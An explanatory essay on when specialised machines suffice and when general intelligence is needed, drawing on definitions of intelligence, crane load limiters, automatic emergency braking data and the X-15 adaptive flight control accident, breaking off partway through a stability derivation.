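# When specialised tools suffice and when machines need general intelligence

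## What is the difference between a specialised tool and a general intelligence?

A specialised tool is a machine designed or trained for one fixed task, or a small set of tasks, and people must change it when the task changes. General intelligence is the ability, which comes in degrees, to learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including ones the designers did not foresee. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build machines with general intelligence since the 1950s, while engineers in every industry have kept building specialised tools, which are usually cheaper and easier to check.

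Specialised tools can go a long way. A crane with a load sensor will not lift a load that is too heavy for it, and a car with automatic emergency braking brakes when its sensors pick up an obstacle that the driver has missed. Both act sensibly and neither understands much. The understanding went in beforehand, when designers worked out which facts about the environment mattered, the environment being everything outside the machine that affects how its actions turn out. The designers also gave each machine a safe fallback, an action that is always available and does little harm, such as refusing the lift or stopping. And they stated an operating domain, the places, speeds and weather in which the machine should work. (Engineers say "operational design domain".)

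These machines can fail at their usual task when the environment is unfamiliar, meaning that its rules or contents differ from those in the machine's design or training. If the ground under the crane is soft, the crane can tip over with a permitted load because it has no way to measure the ground. If the car's detector learned from pictures of upright vehicles, it may miss a lorry lying on its side across the lane. The machines can also fail in ordinary surroundings when the task is new. Even on firm ground, the crane would fail if a site manager asked it to decide which of forty loads should go up first so that the roofers are not kept waiting.

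### How many tasks, and how new

People often confuse the number of tasks a system can do with how well it copes with a task or environment that nobody prepared it for. A phone with a hundred apps does many tasks, but programmers prepared every one of them.

Definitions of AI have long divided over the distinction between specialised tools and general intelligence. Chollet (2019) compares two of them in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, described AI in 1968 as the science of getting machines to do what would take intelligence if people did it, a definition based on the tasks a machine performs. John McCarthy, another founder, cared more about novelty. In a later survey's paraphrase of his view, the aim is a machine that can handle new tasks nobody has prepared it for.

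People can mistake a chess program's skill for general intelligence because they judge it as they would a human player. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that could have learned many other things. The same inference fails for a chess program because its programmers may have done all the learning themselves. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. Chollet points out that a developer who has seen such puzzles can work out their abstract form and write the solution into the program, in which case the developer has passed the test rather than the program.

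*Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) recalls that AI began with the goal of building programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans, then shifted its emphasis to "performance programs", whose competence was highly specialised. Nilsson's later history of AI has a chapter on the products of that shift, *Smart Tools* (Nilsson, 2009), which describes programs that physicians, scientists, engineers and business people use to help with their everyday work, and sometimes to automate it. Its examples include an electrocardiogram machine that estimates the probability of a common form of heart attack, and stock-trading systems that run continuously without a user having to call on them.

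In the 1995 article, Nilsson also thought AI was starting another transition, back towards programs of general, humanlike competence, and he expected these programs to use specialised ones as tools, much as people do. He was early about the transition, since almost a quarter of a century later Chollet still found the field's major successes in special-purpose systems for narrow, well-described tasks. His prediction about tools has held up better, as AI models now routinely use search engines, calculators and other programs. If that prediction is right, a job may need both kinds of machine at once. A general program that uses a calculator for arithmetic is as reliable as the calculator on that part of the work, but it still has to recognise when a problem needs arithmetic.

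### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet divides the range between a machine that cannot handle novelty and a human being into four levels, according to how well a system generalises. He defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those the system has encountered before.

| Rung | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Only cases that leave no uncertainty for the system or its builder | A program that plays noughts and crosses by going through every possibility |
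| Local | New cases of a known kind, within one task or a fixed set of tasks | An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in pictures it has not seen, after training on many labelled ones |
| Broad | A wide category of related tasks and environments, including situations its creators could not foresee, with no further human help | A car that can drive itself anywhere, or a robot that walks into a strange kitchen and makes a cup of coffee |
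| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before | Humans; no machine as of 2019 |

The crane is similar to the noughts-and-crosses program because it only compares one measured number with another. The car's obstacle detector needs local generalisation. Its designers cannot predict which pedestrian will step out, but they know that some will and can collect thousands of examples.

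Local generalisation depends on that supply of examples resembling what comes later. A difference between the situations in a system's training and those it encounters in use is called a distribution shift. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a book-length argument about systems between narrow and general, separates four kinds, which can be illustrated with a self-driving car. Snow may cover a familiar street, changing the camera images but not the right response to them. The owner may move from the country to a city centre, where pedestrians are far more common. A town may change what a road marking means, so that the same image now calls for a different action. Or somebody may put a sticker on a sign to fool the camera. More pictures of snow will deal with the first case but not the third, where what the system learned about the marking is now wrong.

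Chollet judged in 2019 that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of the "broad" level on his scale of generality. That judgement predates the large AI models now in use, so it is out of date as evidence, even if the scale is still useful. He uses "generality" to mean the range of tasks within human experience, and he does not think competence at every possible task is a reasonable goal for AI.

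A situation may be new to a system but familiar to its developers. Chollet therefore distinguishes "system-centric" generalisation, which is the ability to handle situations the system has not met, from "developer-aware" generalisation, which is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. Even a program that learns nothing can show the second kind. If a programmer studies a thousand pictures and writes fixed rules for sorting them, the rules show developer-aware generalisation when they correctly sort pictures the programmer never saw. Many tests do not meet this stricter standard. A set of twenty varied tasks does not measure flexibility if the developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for them. Unseen levels of a video game are a little better, but if the same program generated both the practice levels and the test levels, a good score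 still shows only local generalisation. Developer-aware generalisation is the relevant kind when people ask whether a machine can cope with the unforeseen, because they mean situations its designers did not foresee.

Chollet's definition of intelligence responds to the same worry. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a given task by building in enough prior knowledge or supplying enough training data, and that skill then hides how little the system can do by itself. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. This depends on how much skill it gains over some range of tasks relative to its initial knowledge and experience, allowing for how much the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with equal knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first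 is more intelligent, although someone who watched only the final match could not tell them apart.

Others would leave efficiency out. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the theorists Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that perceives and acts. In a companion paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they considered the AI researcher Pei Wang's rival definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. They rejected the clause about resources as either superfluous or wrong, since in their view only performance across a wide range of environments matters. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) nonetheless groups the two definitions together, because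 both tie intelligence to how an agent interacts with its environment.

The disagreement matters in practice to somebody choosing a machine. Legg and Hutter's definition is close to what a buyer wants to know, which is whether the machine works where it will be used. Chollet's is more useful for guessing what will happen after the job changes. Under either definition, a machine would benefit from a world model, an internal model that predicts what will follow from each possible action, because a good one lets it compare actions it has never tried.

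### Who makes the change

A third way to draw the line depends on how a system's behaviour changes when conditions change, not on which tasks it can do. Under Kriuk's test, a system is narrow in a given setting if a person has to change its behaviour whenever a change in the setting requires it. The alternative is adaptation, in which the machine changes its own behaviour and this restores or improves its performance.

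A very capable model can therefore still be narrow. A large language model translates, summarises and writes code, and Kriuk grants that making models bigger has been very successful at increasing coverage, the variety of tasks they can do. But if people must rewrite the model's instructions, train it further or rebuild the software around it each time it is used somewhere new, then people are doing the adapting. He concludes that most such models are narrow. In his terms, a program that solves only one class of equations, but picks its own step size and grid for each, has adaptivity without generality.

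Narrowness also comes in degrees, since a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. Kriuk proposes a rough index for the other end of the scale:

adaptivity = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose for each task, h_max is the number for a specialist system tuned entirely by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs fifty settings, and the other system needs five and does 95% as well, the index is (1 − 5/50) × 0.95, or about 0.86. He admits that the measure is crude and that developers can game it, for instance by fixing settings during training, where nobody counts them. Still, counting human effort reveals work that performance figures leave out. In his example, a model seems from the outside to run by itself, but a team of five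 engineers retrains it every quarter.

Kriuk lists real advantages of narrow systems: people can bound a fixed system's error rate under defined conditions, which regulators in medicine and transport rely on; they can test it separately and replace it with a better one; and on a stable, well-understood task, it will outperform a general system that uses the same amount of computing. A machine can be completely narrow without any disadvantage if its setting never changes in a way that matters.

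Kriuk's test does not require the adaptation to work, so a machine that alters itself for the worse would escape the label (his separate definition of adaptive intelligence does require competitive performance). A more serious omission is that the test covers only changes to the learning system itself, such as its structure and settings. Kriuk deliberately excludes behaviour that adjusts within a single task, such as a driverless car responding to a blocked street or an AI agent reading an error message and trying another method. His verdict on today's models would probably be milder if he counted such behaviour.

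It is also hard to distinguish instructing a system from altering it. A new employee needs to be told what the job is, and nobody calls the employee narrow for that. Kriuk treats the choice of a prompt, the written instructions given to a model, as human tuning. That seems fair when an engineer spends a week on the wording, but less fair when a user types one plain request. It is just as unclear what counts as part of the system. An AI model usually works inside a harness, the software that gives it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A model that forgets everything between sessions may adapt quite well once a harness stores its notes, so whether the system gets credit for adapting depends on whether it includes the harness.

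Finally, the test does not measure how long a machine can wait for help. The crane can leave its load on the ground until an engineer arrives, but a car in fast traffic may have only a second or two, and stopping there can cause harm. Chollet holds that skill at a specified task is the right measure of a system if and only if people want nothing more from it than handling that task as specified. The rule is sound, but a buyer rarely knows how long the task will stay as specified or how much harm a surprise would do. Which features of a job and its surroundings decide whether a specialised tool is enough?

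## Why do a load-sensing crane and a self-braking car not need general intelligence?

A load-sensing crane and a self-braking car do not need general intelligence because their designers reduced each job to a short calculation and left the rest to a person. The crane is the simpler case because a few sensors and settings supply every number it needs. The car's calculation is just as short, but the car must first recognise what is in front of it.

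### How a crane refuses a load

A mobile crane can lift much more close to its body than at a distance, so its maker publishes a chart of the loads permitted at each operating radius. The manufacturer Manitowoc defines this radius as the horizontal distance from the axis on which the crane turns to the vertical hoist rope. Each permitted load must be small enough that the crane does not tip over, its structure does not break, and its winch can hold the load. According to Tadano, another manufacturer, a load that is safe on a short, steep boom can break a part of the same crane if the boom is longer or lower. Tadano calculates the winch's limit by multiplying its pull on one rope by the number of "parts of line", the lengths of rope that share the load.

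A rated capacity limiter compares the load on the hook with the chart:

1. Sensors measure the length of the boom, its angle and the force of the load, for instance as the pull in the rope.
2. A computer works out the radius from the length and the angle.
3. It looks up the permitted load for that radius and for the way the operator has set up the crane.
4. It divides the actual load by the permitted load, displays the result and warns the operator as it nears 100%.
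5. At the limit it blocks the movements that would make matters worse.

In one maker's manual, *Moment Limiter (Overload Detector)*, the blocked movements are raising the hook, lowering the boom and extending the boom. The operator can still lower the hook, raise the boom or retract it.

Suppose a 20 m boom stands at 60 degrees. Its tip is 20 × cos 60° = 10 m out, ignoring the short distance between the foot of the boom and the crane's turning axis. The chart permits 10 t at that radius, so a load of 8 t is at 80% of capacity. The operator then lowers the boom towards 46 degrees to reach a spot further away. At 46 degrees the radius would be about 14 m, where the chart permits only 6 t, so the load would be at 133% of capacity. If the permitted load falls evenly between the two points, it reaches 8 t at 12 m, and the limiter stops the boom there, at about 53 degrees. The operator can raise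 it again and put the load down nearer the crane.

This procedure does not depend on what the load is or why it is being moved. A crew can do most of it by hand. J. J. Keller's *1926.1416 Operational aids* reproduces a US rule that lets the crew temporarily paint measured marks on the boom or use a measuring device if the boom length indicator fails. A training manual, *Load Rating Chart*, tells operators to use the lower entry when the boom angle falls between two, so a boom at 57 degrees gets the permitted load for 53. It also tells them to measure the radius directly when a lift exceeds 75% of capacity, because the angle indicator is not accurate enough. In the example above, a two-degree error would shift the radius by about 0.6 m and the permitted load by about 0.6 t.

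### What the rules require, and the problem of the override key

US law requires most cranes made after 29 March 2003 that can lift more than 6,000 pounds (about 2.7 t) to have a device that weighs the load, an indicator that shows how close the crane is to its capacity, or a limiter, so a limiter is optional. The operator is responsible for staying within capacity. Under the rules of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the operator can get the load's weight from a recognised source, such as its manufacturer, or calculate it from known dimensions. Alternatively, the operator can start lifting and check the instruments. If the load exceeds 75% of capacity at the longest radius of the lift, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires the operator to establish the weight by another method before going on. The 8 t load in the example would need this second check even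 if it never went beyond 10 m.

The same rules allow much greater reliance on the machine for one narrow job. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) exempts certain lorry-mounted cranes from its construction-crane rules when they deliver sheet goods or packaged building supplies onto a structure, but only if they have a working automatic device that prevents overloads.

European regulators worried instead that operators could switch the limiter off. Mobile cranes had a key that overrode all the limiter's cut-off functions. Crane Briefing's *Tighter rules spark concerns* (2008) describes a plan to abolish the key in normal operation and allow an override only for assembling and dismantling the crane. Users objected strongly, especially in the United States. The dispute was still unresolved when Youdale (2009), in *Amending EN 13000*, reported that the amendment would also cut a crane's speed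 to as little as 15% during an override.

The objectors had a point, because a crane can reach a deadlock, a position that the operator cannot leave using only the movements the limiter still permits. The amended standard, EN 13000:2010, has applied to new mobile cranes in Europe since 1 May 2010. According to KHL's *EN 13000:2010 amendment* (2010), the standard keeps the key but moves it outside the cabin, and using it slows the crane down. For deadlocks, a push button inside the cabin releases some extra capacity at reduced speed. A data logger records any use of the key or the button that leads to an overload, according to Cranes Today. The US crane rules of August 2010 incorporate the earlier edition, *BS EN 13000:2004* (2004).

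There is little evidence that the change prevented accidents. In KHL's *EN 13000 crane accident reduction*, Meissner of the manufacturer Terex Cranes said there had been no reports in Europe of accidents from operating beyond permitted capacity on cranes delivered after May 2010. A director of the European users' association ESTA agreed. Neither said how many such accidents happened before the change or how many new cranes were in use, and a manufacturer has an interest in the answer. Meissner also called the override switch an "enabler" and the decision to exceed the crane's capacity the cause.

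### What the limiter cannot sense

Crane makers acknowledge that their load charts leave out some conditions. The notes to one Manitowoc chart state that the machine must stand level on a firm surface that supports it evenly, and that the operator must allow for swinging loads, wind, adverse conditions and wear. A crane that is tipping over on soft ground can still display a load of 80% of its rated capacity. US rules leave people on the site to check the ground separately, and OSHA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide for the Final Rule for Cranes and Derricks* (2014) covers ground conditions in a different section from the crane's operational aids.

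Wind is a partial exception. One of Tadano's limiter displays can optionally show wind speed, but a reading from one instrument does not predict the next gust or how hard it will push on a large, light panel. DrivingTests.co.nz, a New Zealand training site, warns that high wind adds to the risk of overload even when the load is within the crane's rated capacity. If a load is stuck to the ground, the sensor registers the force in the rope and the limiter may well stop the winch in time, but it cannot distinguish a heavy load from a light one that has caught on something and may jerk free.

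People can also give the limiter wrong information. A US Army manual, *TM 5-3810-307-10*, tells the operator to work out the parts of line and enter the number into the load moment indicator, the instrument that compares the load with the chart. Suppose the 8 t load hangs on four parts of line, each carrying 2 t, and the instrument measures the pull in one of them. If the operator enters two instead of four, then even with every sensor working perfectly, the instrument calculates a load of 4 t and displays 40% of capacity when the true figure is 80%. At the 14 m radius, it would display 67%, and the limiter would allow a lift at 133% of capacity.

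### How a car decides to brake

Automatic emergency braking relies on several kinds of sensor working together, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A camera, a radar or both detect what lies ahead. Software classifies the objects and determines which are in the car's path. It then divides the distance to an object by the speed at which the gap is closing to get the time to collision. The system warns the driver when that time gets short and brakes when it gets shorter still.

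Physics determines how late a self-braking car can start braking. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can slow by 8 m/s every second needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.25 seconds, so if a stationary lorry blocks the lane, full braking must begin at least 1.25 seconds before the car would hit it. This time is the closing speed divided by twice the deceleration, so it grows in proportion to speed, while the stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At 100 km/h the car needs about 48 m and 1.7 seconds.

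An obstacle moving in the same direction is easier to avoid. In one US government test, a car at 45 mph comes up behind another doing a steady 20 mph. The gap closes at only 11 m/s, so with the same brakes the car can avoid contact if it starts braking 8 m away, 0.7 seconds before it would otherwise hit.

The car's calculations are no harder than the crane's. The difficulty is deciding when to brake. Two seconds before a possible collision, an attentive driver may be about to change lanes, and a car that brakes then will annoy or endanger people who had the situation under control. The system can wait until the last moment at low speed, but at high speed it must decide while the driver still has time to steer away, and while the obstacle is further off and appears smaller in the camera's image.

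### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA share data and the non-profit MITRE Corporation analyses them. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) used equipment records from nine manufacturers for 98 million vehicles. MITRE matched these with police reports from 16 US states for 2016 to 2023 and found 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash.

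Crash records do not show how much anyone drove, so the analysts needed a stand-in for time on the road. They used crashes in which somebody else ran into the back of the car, on the assumption that the car's own braking system makes no difference to these. They then compared the ratio of relevant crashes to these control crashes in cars with and without the system. The reduction is:

reduction = 1 − (relevant crashes / control crashes, with the system) ÷ (relevant crashes / control crashes, without it)

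The estimated benefit of pedestrian braking depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Equipped vehicles had 4,168 crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and the like against 290,485 control crashes, and unequipped vehicles had 12,883 against 660,072. The raw figures imply a reduction of about 26%. After adjusting for the age of the model, the driver, the light and other factors, PARTS estimated a reduction of 9%. Newer cars tend to have fewer crashes anyway, so an analysis that ignored the age of the model would wrongly attribute that difference to the brakes.

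A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), broke the results down by the worst injury in each crash:

| Type of crash | Severity | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | All crashes | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
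| Running into the vehicle ahead | Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | Any injury | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | Moderate injury or worse | 7.9% | 2.1% to 13.3% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | Serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5% to 17.8% |

Automatic braking thus roughly halves the crashes it is best suited to prevent. According to the January study, this agrees with earlier research, including work on pickup trucks by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The systems have also improved, with the reduction rising from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. The benefit for pedestrians is real but much smaller, and there were too few pedestrian crashes to show whether it varies with light or weather.

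The reduction in crashes with the vehicle ahead was smaller in the dark, in bad weather, on wet or icy roads and on bends. It was also smaller when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a lorry, although those samples were small. For every extra 1,000 pounds the self-braking car weighed, the reduction was about 4 percentage points smaller.

PARTS found automatic braking less effective on roads with speed limits below 35 mph, and least effective below 25 mph, whereas NHTSA's recent track tests found problems at high speed. Both findings can be true, because drivers don't always travel at the posted limit, and streets with low limits have more junctions, where PARTS also found a smaller effect. PARTS suggests that high speed and drunk or otherwise impaired drivers may partly explain the lower figure for serious and fatal crashes.

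The estimates have some weak points. The manufacturers' records list which cars were built with the system but not whether it was switched on. False braking could also make the system look more effective than it is, because a car that stops for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, which adds to the control crashes. PARTS defends its choice of control with a separate comparison based on miles driven. A bias of this kind would have to be very large to account for a reduction of nearly half, but it matters more for the pedestrian estimate, where the lower end of the interval is already close to zero.

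### Braking for nothing

Some of the clearest complaints about false braking come from lorry drivers. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a report in a US trucking magazine, mentions systems that reacted to the shadow of a bridge or to a guardrail on a bend. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle on the road. Some stopped completely in a lane of traffic. These complaints show that false braking happens but not how often, and evidence from lorries may not apply to cars.

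False braking is hard to eliminate because emergencies are rare and harmless objects are common. Suppose a car passes 50 signs, parked cars, bridges and shadows in every kilometre and travels 20,000 km a year. It would pass a million of them a year, and a system that misjudged one in 100,000 would brake needlessly ten times. Engineers can reduce false braking by making the system wait for stronger evidence, but it will then brake later, or not at all, for some real obstacles.

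The US rule on automatic braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), is meant to limit both kinds of error. NHTSA adopted it in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2024) also includes two tests in which the car must not brake hard, one over a steel plate on the road and one between parked cars. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

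Nearly all new cars already have some form of automatic braking, so the dispute is over how well it must work. The carmakers' association sued in January 2025. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the association argues that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology and would make cars brake erratically. The lawsuit is on hold.

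On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, which is open to public comment, although the headline of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound settled. The agency proposed the delay because 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. It is also asking for data on false braking. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. The group found it especially odd when the same department is trying to speed up the arrival of self-driving cars, which also rely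 on automatic braking.

### Why the car's failures are harder to list

An engineer can list nearly everything that might make a crane's limiter fail. The limiter uses a handful of numbers, each with a known range, and the engineer can calculate the effect of an error in any of them. The important hazards it doesn't account for fit into a few lines of chart notes. Manufacturers already know, for example, that soft ground can cause an accident.

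A camera image consists of millions of numbers, and developers have no list of rules for which combinations of them show a motorcycle. They train the software on examples, rely on local generalisation for vehicles that were not among them, and later find out what it has missed. That is why PARTS could discover the weakness with motorcycles, buses and lorries only by counting crashes after the cars were on the road. Regulators face the same difficulty, because a car can pass both false-braking tests in FMVSS 127 and still brake for the shadow of a bridge.

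The car's system is still useful, and better cameras, more radar and more varied training examples have probably all helped make it more effective. But a low crash rate has to be established from experience, because nobody can derive it from the design.

### Four conditions for a specialised tool

Both machines measure something, apply a rule to the measurements, act on the result and leave the rest to a person. Each part of that arrangement can fail, which suggests four conditions under which a specialised tool is enough:

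- The machine can measure what matters.
- The designers' model covers the situations it will meet.
- A safe fallback exists.
- A person handles whatever remains.

Soft ground is the clearest example of a hazard that a crane's load sensors can miss. When such a gap can be fixed, the fix is usually another sensor, such as the wind gauges used on cranes. General intelligence would not help a crane that had no information about the ground, although it might help one look for signs such as puddles or a fresh trench. A self-braking car has to recognise objects as well as measure their distance. Radar can measure the distance to an object without showing whether it is a child or a bin bag, and darkness makes it harder to identify the object with a camera.

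A machine can also measure everything correctly and apply the wrong model. If the operator enters two parts of line instead of four, the crane uses the wrong column of its chart. The car has a similar problem on a wet road. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s and starts braking 25 m from a stationary lorry. If its software is programmed for a deceleration of 8 m/s² but the tyres can manage only 4, it will hit the lorry at about 14 m/s. Automatic braking prevents fewer crashes on wet roads, though the PARTS data cannot show whether poor grip or poor visibility is the cause. According to Land Line, Lewie Pugh of a US truckers' association gave Congress another example when he said that a tanker with liquid moving around inside must stop quite differently from a trailer full of paper towels.

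The two machines differ most in their fallbacks. A needless stop by a crane wastes a few minutes, so its makers can set the limit cautiously, though there are exceptions, which the European push button for deadlocks is meant to handle. Stopping in fast traffic is dangerous, so the car's fallback is to do nothing and leave the driver in charge, and safety then depends on the driver. The car's makers can't make it cautious simply by moving the braking threshold, because moving it in either direction makes either needless braking or failure to brake more common.

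That relies heavily on the person. Crane operators judge the wind and the ground, but they can also bypass the limiter, which is why the European standard moved the key out of the cabin. Drivers steer, choose the speed and deal with everything the braking system does not recognise. The arrangement is weakest when the driver is drunk or going much too fast. PARTS thinks the braking system's designers did not intend it for those circumstances either, so the driver and the system can both fail in the same crash.

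Having a person there also lowers the standard the machine must meet. Automatic braking is worth fitting if it prevents more harm than it causes, and a system that prevents only half of rear-end crashes easily passes that test. The same record would be unacceptable in a car with no driver. Whether a specialised tool suffices therefore depends on the people working with it as well as on the machine. The same limiter and load chart that are adequate with a trained operator in the cabin would be inadequate on a crane running unattended on a windy site.

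The conditions can also hold when a machine is delivered and stop holding later. Manitowoc includes wear among the things an operator must allow for, because a limiter keeps using the load chart for a sound crane as the real crane ages. Some controllers can retune themselves when the machine they control changes, but the limiter cannot.

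## How far can a machine adapt without general intelligence?

A machine without general intelligence can adapt to a heavier load, a missing leg or even a body it has never controlled, if its designers prepared it for roughly that kind of change. Engineers have flown such machines since the late 1950s. Their methods differ mainly in how much the designers fix in advance and how much the machine learns while running.

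### Looking up a stored setting

Most controllers measure the difference between what a machine is doing and what it should be doing, multiply that error by a number called the gain, and apply a correction of that size in the opposite direction. No single gain suits an aircraft at every speed and height, because the force on a tail surface grows with dynamic pressure, which is half the air density times the square of the speed. If moving the tail 2 degrees corrects an error at one dynamic pressure, about 1 degree is enough at twice that pressure, and a controller that still moves it 2 degrees will overshoot.

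The standard remedy is gain scheduling. Engineers choose several flight conditions, calculate a good gain for each, and store the results in a table. In flight, the controller measures the current condition and looks up the gain for it, much as a crane's limiter looks up the permitted load for a radius. The controller can only select from entries that people set in advance.

This works well as long as the measurements capture everything that matters. If damage halves the force from the tail, the speed and height stay the same, so the controller keeps using a gain that is now half what it should be. The measurements can also be hard to get. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), one attraction of a "self-adaptive" controller was that it needed no air data. The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew from dense air to the edge of space, and its dynamic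 pressure ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot.

### Adjusting a gain to match a model

In model-reference adaptive control, designers specify the response they want, and the controller adjusts its own gain until the actual response matches it. *Regret Analysis* (2025), a comparison of control theory and machine learning, credits the first use to the engineer Whitaker, whose method became known as the "MIT rule".

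In the simplest case, the pilot gives a command r and the aircraft should respond with y_m = r. The controller multiplies the command by its gain θ. The aircraft multiplies the result by an unknown positive number k, its control effectiveness, so the actual response is y = kθr. The error is:

e = y − y_m = (kθ − 1)r

The rule tries to reduce half the squared error, J = e²/2. The slope of J with respect to θ is:

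dJ/dθ = e × kr = k·e·y_m

To reduce J, θ must move against the slope. Nobody knows k, but because it is positive, the designers can fold it into a constant γ that sets the speed of adjustment:

dθ/dt = −γ·e·y_m

When the response is too weak, e is negative and θ rises. When it is too strong, θ falls. Suppose k was 2 and θ was correctly set at 0.5, and then damage halves k to 1, so that θ ought to be 1. With a steady command of 1, γ = 0.5 and one update a second, the controller goes through these steps:

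| Second | Gain θ | Response y | Error e | Change in θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.500 | +0.250 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | −0.250 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.125 | +0.063 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 0.938 | −0.063 | +0.031 |

The controller halves the error every second without having to calculate k or identify why it changed. It can adapt only when it receives an input, because when the stick is at rest, y_m is zero and θ does not change.

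A bigger command makes the same rule fail. If the pilot asks for 3 instead of 1 just after the damage, the error is −1.5 and θ jumps from 0.5 to 2.75. The response is then 8.25, and the next update takes θ to about −5.1, so the aircraft responds in the wrong direction. The one-second steps cause the failure here, but a delay in the aircraft's response can also cause it, because the rule keeps correcting an error that is already disappearing.

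### The X-15 accident

Only the third of the three X-15 aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. It compared the aircraft's motion with a reference model, but kept its gain as high as possible rather than using the MIT rule. In a simple feedback loop with a total gain of L, the response is L/(1 + L) of the model's output. With L = 20, that is 95%. If the controls become half as effective, L falls to 10 and the response is still 91%. Too high a gain makes the aircraft oscillate, so the MH-96 was designed to raise the gain until it detected a slight oscillation and then hold it there.

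One X-15 had an adaptive controller, which worked well on most of its 65 flights. It compensated for a misaligned engine, for lowered landing gear and for an experimental coating that made a tail surface an inch thicker on one side. Pilots rated the two X-15s with conventional controllers about as highly in most phases of flight, but NASA considered the adaptive one superior for flights that left the atmosphere, in which conditions changed fastest during re-entry.

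Major Michael Adams piloted the last flight, on 15 November 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct it to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had tested the motor for high altitude. Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance, and he was using an instrument that could display two different things in the same place. The aircraft drifted off its heading while ground control, which had seen signs of trouble, kept telling him he was in good shape.

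Near the top of its climb the aircraft went into a spin. Adams came out of it after three turns, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth between their limits at their top speed of 26 degrees a second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

The MH-96 had already caused brief losses of control on two flights. NASA's engineers later explained that large commands saturated the electronics, which masked the small oscillation that the system used as its cue to lower the gain, so it raised the gain instead. The tail surfaces then could not keep up. They controlled both pitch and roll, so a pitch demand that used all their movement left none for roll. The same thing happened after the spin.

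The adaptive controller was therefore the last in a chain of failures. Barshi and colleagues judge that the loads from its oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but that the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had called it off in time. They think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

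### Proving that adaptation is stable

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes how researchers spent the 1970s and 1980s developing a theory of stability for adaptive systems, and later decades making those systems robust. The aim was to choose an adjustment rule for which they could prove that the errors would not grow.

The simplest case needs only a small change to the MIT rule. Suppose the aircraft takes time to respond, so that dy/dt = −a·y + kθr, with a positive, and the reference model has the same lag, dy_m/dt = −a·y_m + r. The right gain is 1/k. If φ is the amount by which θ differs from it, the error obeys de/dt = −a·e + kφr. Now replace y_m in the MIT rule with r, giving dθ/dt = −γ·e·r, and define:

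V = e²/2 + kφ²/(2γ)

V is zero only when the error is zero and the gain is right. Differentiating it and substituting the two equations makes the terms containing φ cancel, which leaves:

dV/dt = −a·e²

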